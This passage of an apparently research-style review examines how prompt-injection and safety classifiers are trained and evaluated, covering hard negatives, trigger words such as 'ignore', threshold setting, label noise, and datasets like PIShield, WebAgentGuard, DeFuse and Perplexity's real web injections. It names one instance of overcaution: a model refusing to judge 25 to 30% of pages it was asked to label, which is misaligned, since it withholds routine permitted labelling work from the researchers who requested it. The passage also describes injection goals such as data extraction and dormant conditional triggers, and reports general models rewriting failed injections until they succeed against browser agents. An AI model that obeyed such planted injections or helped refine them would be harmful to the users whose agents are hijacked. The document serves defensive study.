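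They added two kinds of benign example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications the probes were trained on. The last column covers instructions meant for human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting, which no probe was trained on.

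| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Instructions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each addition mainly fixed the confusion it was designed for, and both also helped with the instructions. The full method also added ordinary moments from clean runs and attacks without special formatting. In applications the probes had never seen, it flagged only 58% of unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for a standard probe at the same threshold. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, so part of that gap comes from keeping the threshold fixed.

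Prompts rewritten this way are relatively safe to label as benign because the developer removes the whole attack. Rewriting a harmful request is riskier. If a model softens the wording but the new prompt would still get the same dangerous answer, a harmful prompt enters the benign class and the classifier learns to let similar ones through.

### Trigger words in harmless text

Words such as "ignore" often appear in injections, but they also appear in benign prompts, such as a programmer's question about whether a compiler warning is safe to ignore. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces the NotInject test to measure how often such words cause false alarms.

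1. They ranked words by frequency in benign prompts and in attacks, and calculated the difference $\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$ for each word $w$. A word ranked 2,000th in benign prompts and 50th in attacks scores 1,950.
2. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.
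4. The model checked the sentences for possible injections, and people reviewed them.

| Classifier | NotInject prompts flagged | Other benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
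| GPT-4o with a written prompt | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word and 54% of those with three. Llama Guard 3 almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed most attacks, so a low false positive rate on NotInject means little without the recall. Prompt Guard's result may partly reflect how the test counted the model's labels. Jacob and colleagues found that its "injection" label applied even to greetings, and Prompt Guard's developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what they meant by an injection. Counting only that label, Jacob and colleagues measured a 2.9% false positive rate on their own data.

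To reduce false alarms in InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing these tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch with the sentences added. Increasing the number of added sentences from 500 to 2,000 cut the false alarm rate on NotInject from 25% to 7%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 81% to 71%. They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the test data.

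The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit, because the same model wrote both the test and the extra training sentences from the same instructions. On hard negatives from another benchmark, the method cut false alarms only from 12.1% to 8.9%. Li and Liu also found that before they added the harmless sentences, adding 435 synthetic attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets raised false alarms on NotInject from 25% to 36%, so new attacks may need matching benign examples.

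### Over-blocking in 2026

Trigger words still cause false alarms in newer systems. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting one trigger token into harmless text raised refusals by 40 to 50%, in both classifiers and models trained to resist injections. Comparable neutral tokens had no such effect. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Classifiers can therefore do well on NotInject, but its sentences are short and artificial.

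Security writing is harder to classify because it discusses or quotes attacks without carrying them out. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested classifiers on 2,386 such documents, including white papers and red-team reports. A simple word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of them, and a 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Raising the word-based classifier's threshold reduced its false-positive rate to 12.3%, which is still too high for a company whose staff read security reports all day.

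Shire and Kim found that adding hard negatives to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on specially written prompts, but left many on security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data and still flagged about a third of these public prompts. Adding more hard negatives of the same kind did not fix this, and neither did changing the threshold. None of the three detectors they trained could reach an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives that resemble the public prompts, which seems the obvious next experiment.

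### Class balance

Jacob and colleagues trained on about 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign texts. An even split is useful for learning, because a set of 20,000 with one attack per thousand would contain only 20 attacks. But it also teaches the classifier that half of all prompts are malicious. If a share $\pi_0$ of the training data and a share $\pi$ of live traffic is malicious, the corrected odds for a text with score $p$ are:

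$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}$$

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a prompt is an attack. If only one live prompt in a thousand is an attack, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A prompt would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being an attack. This correction assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities on the training data and that only the share of attacks changes. In practice the harmless text changes too, so developers usually set the threshold by experiment.

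### Setting the threshold on benign traffic

1. Collect harmless texts from the application that the classifier will protect, and keep them out of training.
2. Score them all and rank them.
3. Choose a target false positive rate and put the threshold where that share of the texts lies above it.
4. Measure recall on separate attacks, and repeat the procedure when the traffic or the classifier changes.

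With 10,000 texts and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, only ten texts lie above the threshold. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. The texts may also include undetected attacks. If one logged prompt in a thousand is an attack, those ten texts could all be attacks, and the developer would set the threshold too high. People therefore need to read the highest-scoring texts before the developer sets the threshold.

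The default threshold of 0.5 can be far from the right one. On Jacob and colleagues' test data, Prompt Guard needed a threshold of 0.99988 to bring its false positive rate down to about 1%, and it then caught 12.8% of attacks. At the same false positive rate, their own 8-billion-parameter classifier caught 94.8%, and a version about the size of the competing classifiers caught 43.2%. They chose all these thresholds on the test data and later wrote that they should have used separate validation data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also sets thresholds on its test data and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

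A threshold may not work as well after a classifier is retrained or used in a new application. Shire and Kim trained one model five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Kale and Vishwanath set their probe's threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The probe then caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in those applications and 82% in new ones. The normal outputs were simulated, so results on real traffic might differ.

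For agents, even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If an agent reads ten tool outputs during a task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 9.6% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

### One generator for both classes, or human-written benign text?

If an uncensored model writes the attacks and people write the benign prompts, a classifier may learn to tell a model's writing from a person's. Using one generator for both classes makes that shortcut less useful. The developer can also request pairs of prompts that differ only in purpose, and an uncensored model is less likely to refuse to write the harmful prompt or to make the harmless one too tame.

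But a classifier trained this way may get no examples of the typing errors, pasted documents and half-finished questions that real users send. WildGuard, for example, did much worse on ToxicChat when trained without its small share of prompts from real chats. Similarly, Shire and Kim's specially written hard negatives helped little on prompts from public collections.

Mixing sources can work, as the JPMorgan classifier showed with synthetic attacks and real harmless queries. Classifiers trained on model-written benign text can also work on human prompts. Jacob and colleagues trained partly on prompts written by an OpenAI model and got an AUROC of 0.998 on a test set whose benign text was largely human-written. However, they did not compare human-written and model-written benign examples while keeping the attacks the same.

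The evidence favours using one generator to write both the attack and the benign prompt in each matched pair, then adding real benign text for coverage. The training data should also include some human-written attacks, so that the classifier does not learn to treat human style as a sign that a prompt is benign. A developer with only a few hundred real harmless prompts should probably save most of them for setting the threshold and testing, because synthetic text cannot show how often the classifier will flag real users' harmless prompts.

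## How do training sets for prompt injection differ?

Because an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, its label has to depend on who wrote it and where it appears. If a customer asks a bookshop's AI assistant to recommend only one publisher's novels, the assistant should do so, but the same sentence is an attack when the publisher hides it in a web page.

Real injections seldom ask for anything illegal. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 38,675 injected web pages by risk, most of them with injections from live websites. The team came from two universities and Perplexity, which has a browser agent that reads and operates web pages for its user. Only 438 pages (1%) fell into the category for harmful or illegal requests. The largest category was manipulative use of AI, with 28,103 pages (73%), and 7,198 pages (19%) tried to extract data.

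### Labels, inputs and generators

An annotator can usually label a harmful request from its text alone, but needs to know the source of the text to label an injection. The classifier needs the source as input too. Suppose a training set contains one sentence 100 times, 50 times as a user's request and 50 times inside a web page, and the classifier receives only the sentence. It gives all 100 copies the same score, so it gets half of them wrong at any threshold. A score of 0.5 minimises the loss. More generally, if a share $q$ of the copies are attacks, the error rate across all the copies cannot fall below $\min(q, 1-q)$.

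The label can also depend on what the application is for. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) studies a programming tutor that should give hints but withhold complete solutions. Asking a coding assistant for a full program is normal, but the study counts the same request to the tutor as an attack. On 369 synthetic attacks and 111 harmless questions, Prompt Guard missed 38% of the attacks and flagged four harmless questions. A filter with rules written for the tutor missed 46% of the attacks and flagged no harmless questions, so tailoring rules to the application did not guarantee better detection.

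Developers supply the missing context in different ways. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs its classifier only on outside material, such as emails and tool results, and treats any instruction there as an attack, without showing the classifier the user's request. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also shows its classifier the user's task, so it can compare the instructions on the page with that task.

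Because most injected instructions are ordinary, a developer rarely needs an uncensored model to write them. Both teams took their injected instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trained their classifier, DeFuse, using a program that fills in sentence templates. Aligned models will also help write real attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 rewrite injections that had failed against browser agents, and the new versions succeeded far more often. An uncensored model may still help with the few injections that ask for something harmful.

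However, refusals can interfere with labelling. When the same team asked Claude Fable 5.1 whether pages contained an injection, it refused to answer for 25 to 30% of them.

The three training sets differ most in where each class comes from.

| Classifier | Benign examples | Attacks | What the classifier reads | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 10,000 texts from Alpaca and Wikipedia | 10,000 texts that contain an Alpaca instruction | Outside text | Any instruction at all |
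| WebAgentGuard | 2,762 web pages by GPT-5 | 2,613 such pages with an Alpaca instruction added | User's task, page text and screenshot | A sentence unrelated to the page |
| DeFuse | 3,922 Enron emails | 3,922 sentences built from templates | 15 words at a time | The style of the emails or the templates |

### PIShield: every instruction is an attack

PIShield, from October 2025, is a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Each Alpaca example has an instruction and sometimes an input to work on, such as a passage to summarise. Zou and colleagues used 5,000 of these inputs, without their instructions, as clean examples. They took another 5,000 from Wikipedia, with lengths from 100 to 10,000 words. They made the contaminated examples in three ways:

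- 2,500 consist of a clean Alpaca input with a complete Alpaca example appended.
- 2,500 consist of an Alpaca instruction on its own.
- 5,000 are Wikipedia passages with an instruction inserted at a random position.

None of the clean examples contains an instruction, so the probe can separate the classes by detecting instructions of any kind. The probe seems to rely on an ability the language model gained in chat training. When the team tried the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, no layer gave good results.

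On datasets outside the training set, PIShield flagged an average of 0.5% of benign texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. The team made six of the eight attack sets by inserting instructions into the benign test texts, much as it had made the training data. On the other two, PIShield missed 6% of the 1,000 attacks in one and 2% of the 55 in the other.

The benign tests are mainly passages, stories and answer choices, which rarely contain instructions, so they don't measure how often PIShield would flag a recipe, a software manual or a colleague's email asking for a file. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions in outside text can cause false alarms, as they did in Kale and Vishwanath's probes.

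Szczepaniak and colleagues later tested the released version of PIShield on short documents in the style of instructions and chats. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the benign documents, it caught only 13.4% of attacks. The attacks were of an unusual kind that was not in PIShield's training data, but the benign documents probably contributed too. PIShield gives high scores to benign documents that contain instructions, so the threshold has to be higher to avoid flagging them. In simulated agent traffic, which is mostly structured data from tools, PIShield stopped more attacks than the two other released classifiers in the comparison.

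### WebAgentGuard: GPT-5 writes the web pages

Chen, Cao and colleagues wanted web pages on many subjects for WebAgentGuard, released in April 2026. They considered real websites too hard to collect and control, so they built their own pages in four steps.

1. GPT-5 wrote 20 web pages for each of 164 topics, in styles drawn at random from a list of 230.
2. The team checked five pages per topic to confirm that they were harmless.
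3. GPT-5 wrote a user's task to go with each page.
4. To make attacks, the team inserted Alpaca instructions at random positions in these pages and took new screenshots.

The classifier is a vision-language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate GPT-5's written reasoning on 1,921 examples. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on 3,454 more, with a reward of 1 for a correct label in the required format and 0 otherwise. On VPI-Bench, an external set of visual attacks on agents, the larger model's recall rose from 42% to 84% after the first stage and to 88% after the second.

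| Test of the larger model | Attacks caught | Benign pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pages made like the training data | 98.4% | 0% |
| Popular websites with malicious pop-ups added | 90.2% | About 8% |
| VPI-Bench | 87.6% | No benign pages |
| EIA (attacks that try to leak private data) | 93.7% | No benign pages |

The 8% false positive rate follows from the accuracy, precision and recall that Chen, Cao and colleagues report for the pop-up test, and it is the only one available from the outside tests. The team also ran the classifier alongside web agents on WebArena, a set of harmless web tasks. The agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the classifier on, and letting users overrule false alarms recovered part of the loss. Real websites are full of banners and adverts unrelated to the main text, and GPT-5's pages may be too tidy to prepare a classifier for them.

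GPT-5 wrote the pages for both classes, so neither a page's topic nor its design reveals the label. The inserted sentence still might, because it asks for an unrelated task at a random place on the page. A classifier that learns to detect out-of-place sentences would catch careless attacks but could miss an instruction written to suit the page.

### DeFuse: old emails and assembled attacks

Szczepaniak and colleagues built DeFuse to catch injections that stay dormant until some condition is met later in the conversation. They found no existing dataset of these, so they wrote a program that combines items from five lists: 32 sentence patterns, about 89 optional opening phrases, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 malicious instructions. Even without the opening phrases, the number of possible attacks is large:

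$$32 \times 10 \times 24 \times 104 = 798{,}720$$

The 3,922 attacks in the training set use only 104 distinct malicious instructions, so each instruction appears about 38 times on average. Small instruction lists also make it hard to keep training and test data separate. A related generator for ordinary injections produced only 927 distinct instructions for 2,002 test examples, all of which overlapped with the training pool. The team therefore did not report detection rates on those examples for its retrained classifiers.

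The benign half consists of unedited emails from the energy company Enron. Corporate emails and template sentences differ in length, subject and vocabulary, so a classifier could separate them without learning anything about conditions. DeFuse uses a linear classifier on word vectors. It scores 15-word windows, each starting five words after the last, and gives the document the highest score. This takes about a millisecond for a short document.

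The team set the DeFuse threshold to flag about 5% of benign Enron emails, then tested DeFuse at that threshold on four collections of other kinds of text. The table gives the share of benign texts that DeFuse flagged.

| Source | Median length in words | Cut to 100 words | At full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails kept out of training | 200 | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 200 | 6.3% | 9.3% |
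| Web pages (C4) | 212 | 6.3% | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia | 979 | 8.5% | 46.0% |
| US government reports | 6,690 | 5.5% | 83.9% |

The threshold carries over well to new subjects but badly to longer texts. If each group of 15 words has a probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, and the $N$ groups are independent, the probability for the whole document is:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.01$ and the 402 groups in a 2,000-word document, this is 98%. The groups overlap, so they are not independent, but the formula explains why the rate climbs steeply. A developer would need a different threshold for each range of lengths.

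DeFuse caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in every collection. This is weak evidence that it would catch new attacks, because the attacks came from the same generator as the training data and only the benign text was unfamiliar. For a stricter test, the team held out 30% of the items in each list. DeFuse then caught 88% of attacks at a false positive rate of 4.7%, even though the attackers' goals were the same in the training and test data.

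DeFuse's results on simulated agent traffic depended heavily on the threshold. Without a defence, 34% of the attacks succeeded. With DeFuse, 26% succeeded at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 3% succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Perplexity's move from generated to real attacks

Perplexity's first public dataset, *BrowseSafe* (2025), had 14,719 pages, about half with synthetic attacks. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, the company said its classifier detected 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 35% for Prompt Guard 2.

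In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept most of these attacks and added a much larger number of real ones, because results on synthetic injections may not predict results on live websites. They took the real attacks from pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read over the previous year.

1. They took pages that a classifier or one of 25 text patterns had marked as suspicious. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957.
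2. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice. The team kept the 58,036 pages (5%) that got at least four of the six votes.
3. A Claude model rewrote each page to remove private information but left the injection as it was. Another model checked every page, and people checked about 10%.
4. The team made a control copy of each page without the injection. It also checked that the injection survived in four formats that agents read: HTML, Markdown, a screenshot and an accessibility tree (a structured outline of the page).

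After further checks, 32,187 pairs with real injections remained. The team added 6,488 pairs from the older dataset and used 29,500 of the combined pairs for training.

Perplexity's injections are more varied in some ways than those in the three research datasets. In 24% of pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. WebAgentGuard's generated pages are all in English. Most of Perplexity's injections are in plain view, with 76% in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts or shared documents and under 2% in hidden text.

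Using real injections does not remove every bias. The first two steps favour attacks that existing tools already recognise, because the judges never saw an injection that both the classifier and the patterns missed. After the third step, a real injection may be the only passage on its page that Claude did not rewrite, so a classifier could learn to spot the change in style.

Perplexity trained two classifiers on these pairs, one for text and one for screenshots, each with 0.8 billion parameters. For an attacked page $x^+$ and its control $x^-$, the loss is:

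$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}(f(x^+),1) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}(f(x^-),0)\big] + \lambda\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's raw score, before conversion to a probability. The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the classifier unless the attacked page scores higher than its control by about $m$. Suppose $m$ is 1 and the attacked page scores 3. The penalty before weighting is 0.97 if the control scores 2.5, and 0.02 if it scores −2. The classifier therefore gains little from features that both pages share, such as the topic or button labels.

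On the 9,175 test pairs, the text classifier had an F1 of 0.98 on HTML and 0.93 on Markdown and accessibility trees, and it flagged 1 to 7% of benign pages. GPT-6 Astra, working from a written prompt, had an F1 of about 0.91 to 0.92 in all three formats and flagged 14 to 15% of benign pages. Perplexity's classifier costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $19 for the most advanced general models.

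The test pages went through the same process as the training pages, which favours the trained classifier. GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well on HTML and Markdown, so HTML does not seem to make the attacks much easier to recognise. Part of the trained classifier's advantage on HTML may come from traces left in the page's code when the injection was inserted.

The same study supports using a separate classifier. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, that model had flagged the injection when asked only to look for one.

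### Attacks from contests

Contests produce a different kind of attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that the data from Tensor Trust and from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge involving an email assistant, reflects the feedback each contest gave its participants. People who see an attempt fail will try something else, so the data should contain more attacks that work against that contest's target.

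Someone who plants a prompt injection on a website may never learn whether any agent obeyed it. When the team replayed injections from its mostly real collection against seven agents, the injections succeeded in only 0.5 to 4% of 1,024 tasks. Training data of this kind covers many kinds of page but contains few effective attacks.

PIShield, WebAgentGuard and DeFuse don't train on contest attacks or report tests on them, so their results don't show whether generated injections prepare a classifier for persistent human attackers. Training on synthetic attacks did teach the JPMorgan classifier to recognise real ones, but that classifier protected a single search tool from the tool's own users. Perplexity's data would allow a broader test of indirect injections. A researcher could train one classifier on the 6,488 older pairs and another on an equal number of real ones, then compare their recall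 on unseen real injections at the same false positive rate.

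## How often are the labels wrong, and what does that do to the classifier?

Comparing two training sets on recall assumes that the labels are right. Checks of safety datasets have found wrong labels on under 1% to about 15% of examples, and people often disagree about how to label the same text. The damage to a classifier depends on which examples are mislabeled as well as how many.

Developers label text in four ways, each with its own typical error.

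| Labelling method | Where the label comes from | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the developer asked the generator to write | The text does not match the request |
| Teacher | One existing classifier | The student learns the teacher's blind spots |
| Panel | A vote among several models | All the models make the same mistake |
| People | Human annotators | Annotators interpret the policy differently |

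### Using the instruction as the label

This method takes the least work because the label is set before the text is written. HiveTraceGuard-Pro used it for the rows it generated cell by cell.

The most obvious error is a refusal labelled as an attack. Without its bypass, HarmAug's generator produced an instruction in 13.02% of 10,000 attempts. A developer who labelled every output "harmful" and filtered nothing would add about 8,700 refusals to the training set as attacks. This is hypothetical, because HarmAug took its labels from Llama Guard 3 instead of assuming that every output was harmful.

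Refusals are easy to remove because they repeat a few stock phrases. Text that is too mild, like some of the rewritten forum posts described earlier, is harder to spot.

Harmful text can also end up in a benign cell, for instance when a softened request is still dangerous or when the generator doesn't follow its instructions, as happened with Apple's generator. Searching for refusal phrases finds none of these errors, so a person or a model has to judge the text itself.

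### Using a teacher's labels

A teacher classifier bases its labels on the text and takes very little compute to run. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to sort about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm, which took roughly eight hours on one small graphics card. It then trained several much smaller student models on those labels.

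The team found two kinds of labeling error by the teacher, Llama Guard 3, in datasets where they already knew the answer. It often failed to flag personal information in a synthetic dataset where every example contains some, and it marked as safe about 240 prompts from two collections made up entirely of harmful requests. The team added the missing label to all 1,711 rows of the personal-information dataset. For the other 240 prompts, they first used a smaller version of Llama Guard, which settled about 140, and then the source datasets' own labels, which settled 11 more. They dropped the remaining 90.

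These corrections made no clear difference. In a single comparison using the smallest student, they lowered macro F1 on the main test from 0.443 to 0.422 and raised it on adversarial prompts from 0.521 to 0.534. Cruz Filho and colleagues treat both changes as noise. The corrections affected at most 2.6% of the training rows, so a large effect was unlikely. They also fixed only the errors the team could see, and most of the corpus had no known answers to check the teacher's labels against.

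The students' errors resembled their teacher's. On harmful prompts that the teacher, Llama Guard 3, had never labelled, it missed 26% and the student with half a billion parameters missed 29%. A smaller student missed only 23% but flagged 10% of harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 5%. Teacher and students were all weak on personal information, harmful advice and non-violent crime. The team blames the definitions of these categories, since models of every size did badly on them. But students trained on a teacher's labels would be weak in the same places anyway, so the students' results can't show whether the definitions are at fault.

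HarmAug's teacher and student models both did badly on CipherChat, a set of enciphered attacks, with an AUPRC below 0.5. The student may have learned this weakness from the teacher's labels, or the training data may have had too few enciphered prompts.

### Using a panel's vote

A vote can correct one model's mistakes if the others don't share them. Suppose three models are each wrong on a share $e$ of texts, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

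$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

If three models each mislabel 10% of texts and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of texts. The errors are probably not independent, though, because language models learn from much of the same text. If all three mislabel the same 5% of texts, the majority vote is wrong on at least 5%.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labelled its training data by a vote among several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set. This is a good result, but the set was small and all the models came from one family.

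The rule for settling disagreements between labellers also affects the labels. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) relabelled WildGuardMix by category of harm, using Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o. They settled disagreements between the two models using the existing labels and a third model, Llama 3.1 405B. The third model tended to flag violations, so the final labels lean towards "harmful", and a classifier trained on them probably will too.

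Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the generated part of WildGuardMix, moving any item that didn't match its intended label to the category it fitted. They then had people label 500 of the items to compare with GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority vote on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, 95% for whether the reply was a refusal, and 82% for whether the reply was harmful. If the human votes are right, about one in twelve of GPT-4's prompt-harm labels is wrong.

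### How far do people agree?

The human votes are not certain to be right either. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and $P_e$ is the share who would agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If annotators use two labels equally often, $P_e$ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.55 means that about 78% of pairs agree.

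The lowest figures come from crowd workers and the highest from a team that applied a published safety policy. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) used 12 annotators, working at Nvidia's request, to label about 26,000 conversations with a language model, making 86,736 separate judgements. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) used three people to label replies to nine known kinds of attack.

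| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Whether a reply is a refusal | Kappa 0.72 |
| Rao and colleagues | Whether a prompt is harmful | Kappa 0.55 |
| Rao and colleagues | Whether a reply is harmful | Kappa 0.50 |
| Kumar, Jain and colleagues | Whether a prompt or reply is harmful | Alpha 0.46 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Which harms a conversation contains | About 74%, not corrected for chance |
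| Suleymanov and colleagues | Whether a reply breaks a written policy | Kappa 0.786 |

Carelessness doesn't explain most of this disagreement. Rao and colleagues' annotators agreed much better on whether a reply was a refusal, which is close to a question of fact, than on whether it was harmful, which depends on the annotator's threshold for harm. In the PolyGuard study, individual annotators often disagreed, but the majority's labels for an English text and for its translation almost always matched (alpha 0.94).

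A written policy probably helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suleymanov and colleagues' kappa ranged from 0.475 for one kind of attack to 1 for another. Their figures aren't directly comparable with the other figures, because replies to deliberate attacks may be easier to judge than ordinary conversations.

Some errors come from applying a whole conversation's label to a single message. Annotators for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a later Nvidia dataset with the same level of agreement, voted on whole conversations, and the developers also used each vote as the prompt's label. A harmless question that got a harmful reply could therefore be labelled "unsafe". The developers had several language models relabel the replies in unsafe conversations, because the assistant might have refused a harmful prompt.

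### What wrong labels do to the scores

The standard model of label noise assumes that errors strike at random within each class. Suppose a share $a$ of benign texts carry the label "harmful" and a share $b$ of harmful texts carry the label "benign". If $p$ is the true probability that a text is harmful, the probability that its label is "harmful" is:

$$\tilde{p} = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

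The first term covers correctly labeled harmful texts, and the second covers mislabeled benign texts. A classifier with enough data and capacity learns $\tilde{p}$ instead of $p$.

If $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0$, a text whose true probability of being harmful is 0.44 gets a score of about $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.44 = 0.50$. A developer who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 will flag some texts that are more likely to be benign than harmful. Raising the threshold to 0.55 corrects this.

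$a$ is a share of the benign texts, not of the texts in harmful cells. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts from harmful cells are actually benign, and the corpus has another 10,000 correctly labelled benign texts, then $a$ is 1,000 out of 11,000, or 9.1%.

As long as $a + b$ is less than 1, a text with a higher $p$ still gets a higher score. Random errors therefore don't change the ranking, although the classifier needs more data to learn it. Setting the threshold on clean benign traffic, as described earlier, already corrects for most of the shift.

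Ghosh and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Their annotators could label an ambiguous conversation "Needs Caution", and about 13% of the dataset has that label. The team fine-tuned Llama Guard on the data twice, counting these conversations as unsafe in one version and safe in the other. On three tests, the two versions' AUPRC differed by at most 0.004, but their F1 differed by as much as 0.09. Changing the labels moved scores across the threshold but hardly affected their ranking. This is only a loose test of the prediction, because the relabeled conversations were ambiguous cases rather than random errors.

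### Why generator errors are worse than random ones

Real labelling errors cluster in particular topics and kinds of text, so the random model can be badly wrong. If the 8,700 refusals in the HarmAug example were combined with 10,000 correctly labelled benign texts, $a$ would be 47%, and the formula predicts that a threshold of 0.5 would flag any text with a true probability above about 7%. But the refusals all resemble one another, so the classifier would mostly learn that refusals are harmful. That would matter little for a classifier that reads users' prompts, but one that reads replies would flag an assistant for refusing.

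Label errors do more damage when they are concentrated in one topic than when they are spread evenly. When asked for harmful text on the most sensitive subjects, an aligned generator tends to refuse or write something mild, which may then be labeled "harmful". Suppose that 40% of the benign texts about self-harm are mislabeled this way, while labels on other subjects are correct. A classifier that learns these labels and has a threshold of 0.5 would flag any self-harm text with more than a 0.17 true probability of being harmful. If more than 50% of the benign texts were mislabeled, it would flag every text on the subject, including a request for a helpline number. Raising the threshold for all subjects would fix the problem for self-harm but let through attacks that involve other subjects.

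A teacher's blind spot has the opposite effect. If a teacher labels 60% of one kind of attack as benign, the student gives a clear example of that attack a score of 0.4. The student would miss all of these attacks, even though the teacher caught 40% of them. This assumes the student can't distinguish the attacks the teacher caught from the ones it missed. If it can, it will copy the teacher's pattern instead.

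*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) studies such a case using online comments. It replaced 95% of the human labels with a classifier's predictions to imitate a developer who has few human labels. Earlier research had shown that classifiers trained on these comments are more accurate for some identity groups than for others. Comments that mention certain groups are more often toxic in the data, and the classifiers exaggerate this pattern. A new classifier trained on such predictions would therefore learn from labels that are least reliable for particular groups.

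### Audits of existing datasets

Developers who reuse public datasets inherit their errors. *Protect* (2025) reports that many labels in public safety datasets were assigned by matching keywords without regard to context. Training on such labels directly rewards a classifier for flagging trigger words. The team had a language model explain its judgement of each text and propose a new label, which could change from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

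Suleymanov and colleagues used a system in which language models argue over a text on the basis of a written policy to help audit existing labels. They changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed. Even under this strict rule, they changed 14.67% of the labels from BeaverTails, a safety dataset of questions and answers, and 14.44% of those from ToxicChat. A classifier that always agreed with the auditors would be only about 85% accurate when scored against the original labels. The samples were small, and some changes may reflect a different policy from the one the original annotators had in mind.

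Wrong labels in a test set matter most when developers claim very low error rates. If 3% of the texts labelled "benign" in a test set are really attacks, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 3%. According to *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), an audit of ten popular test sets, mostly of images and ordinary text, found wrong labels on an average of 3.4% of items. Correcting the labels changed which models scored highest.

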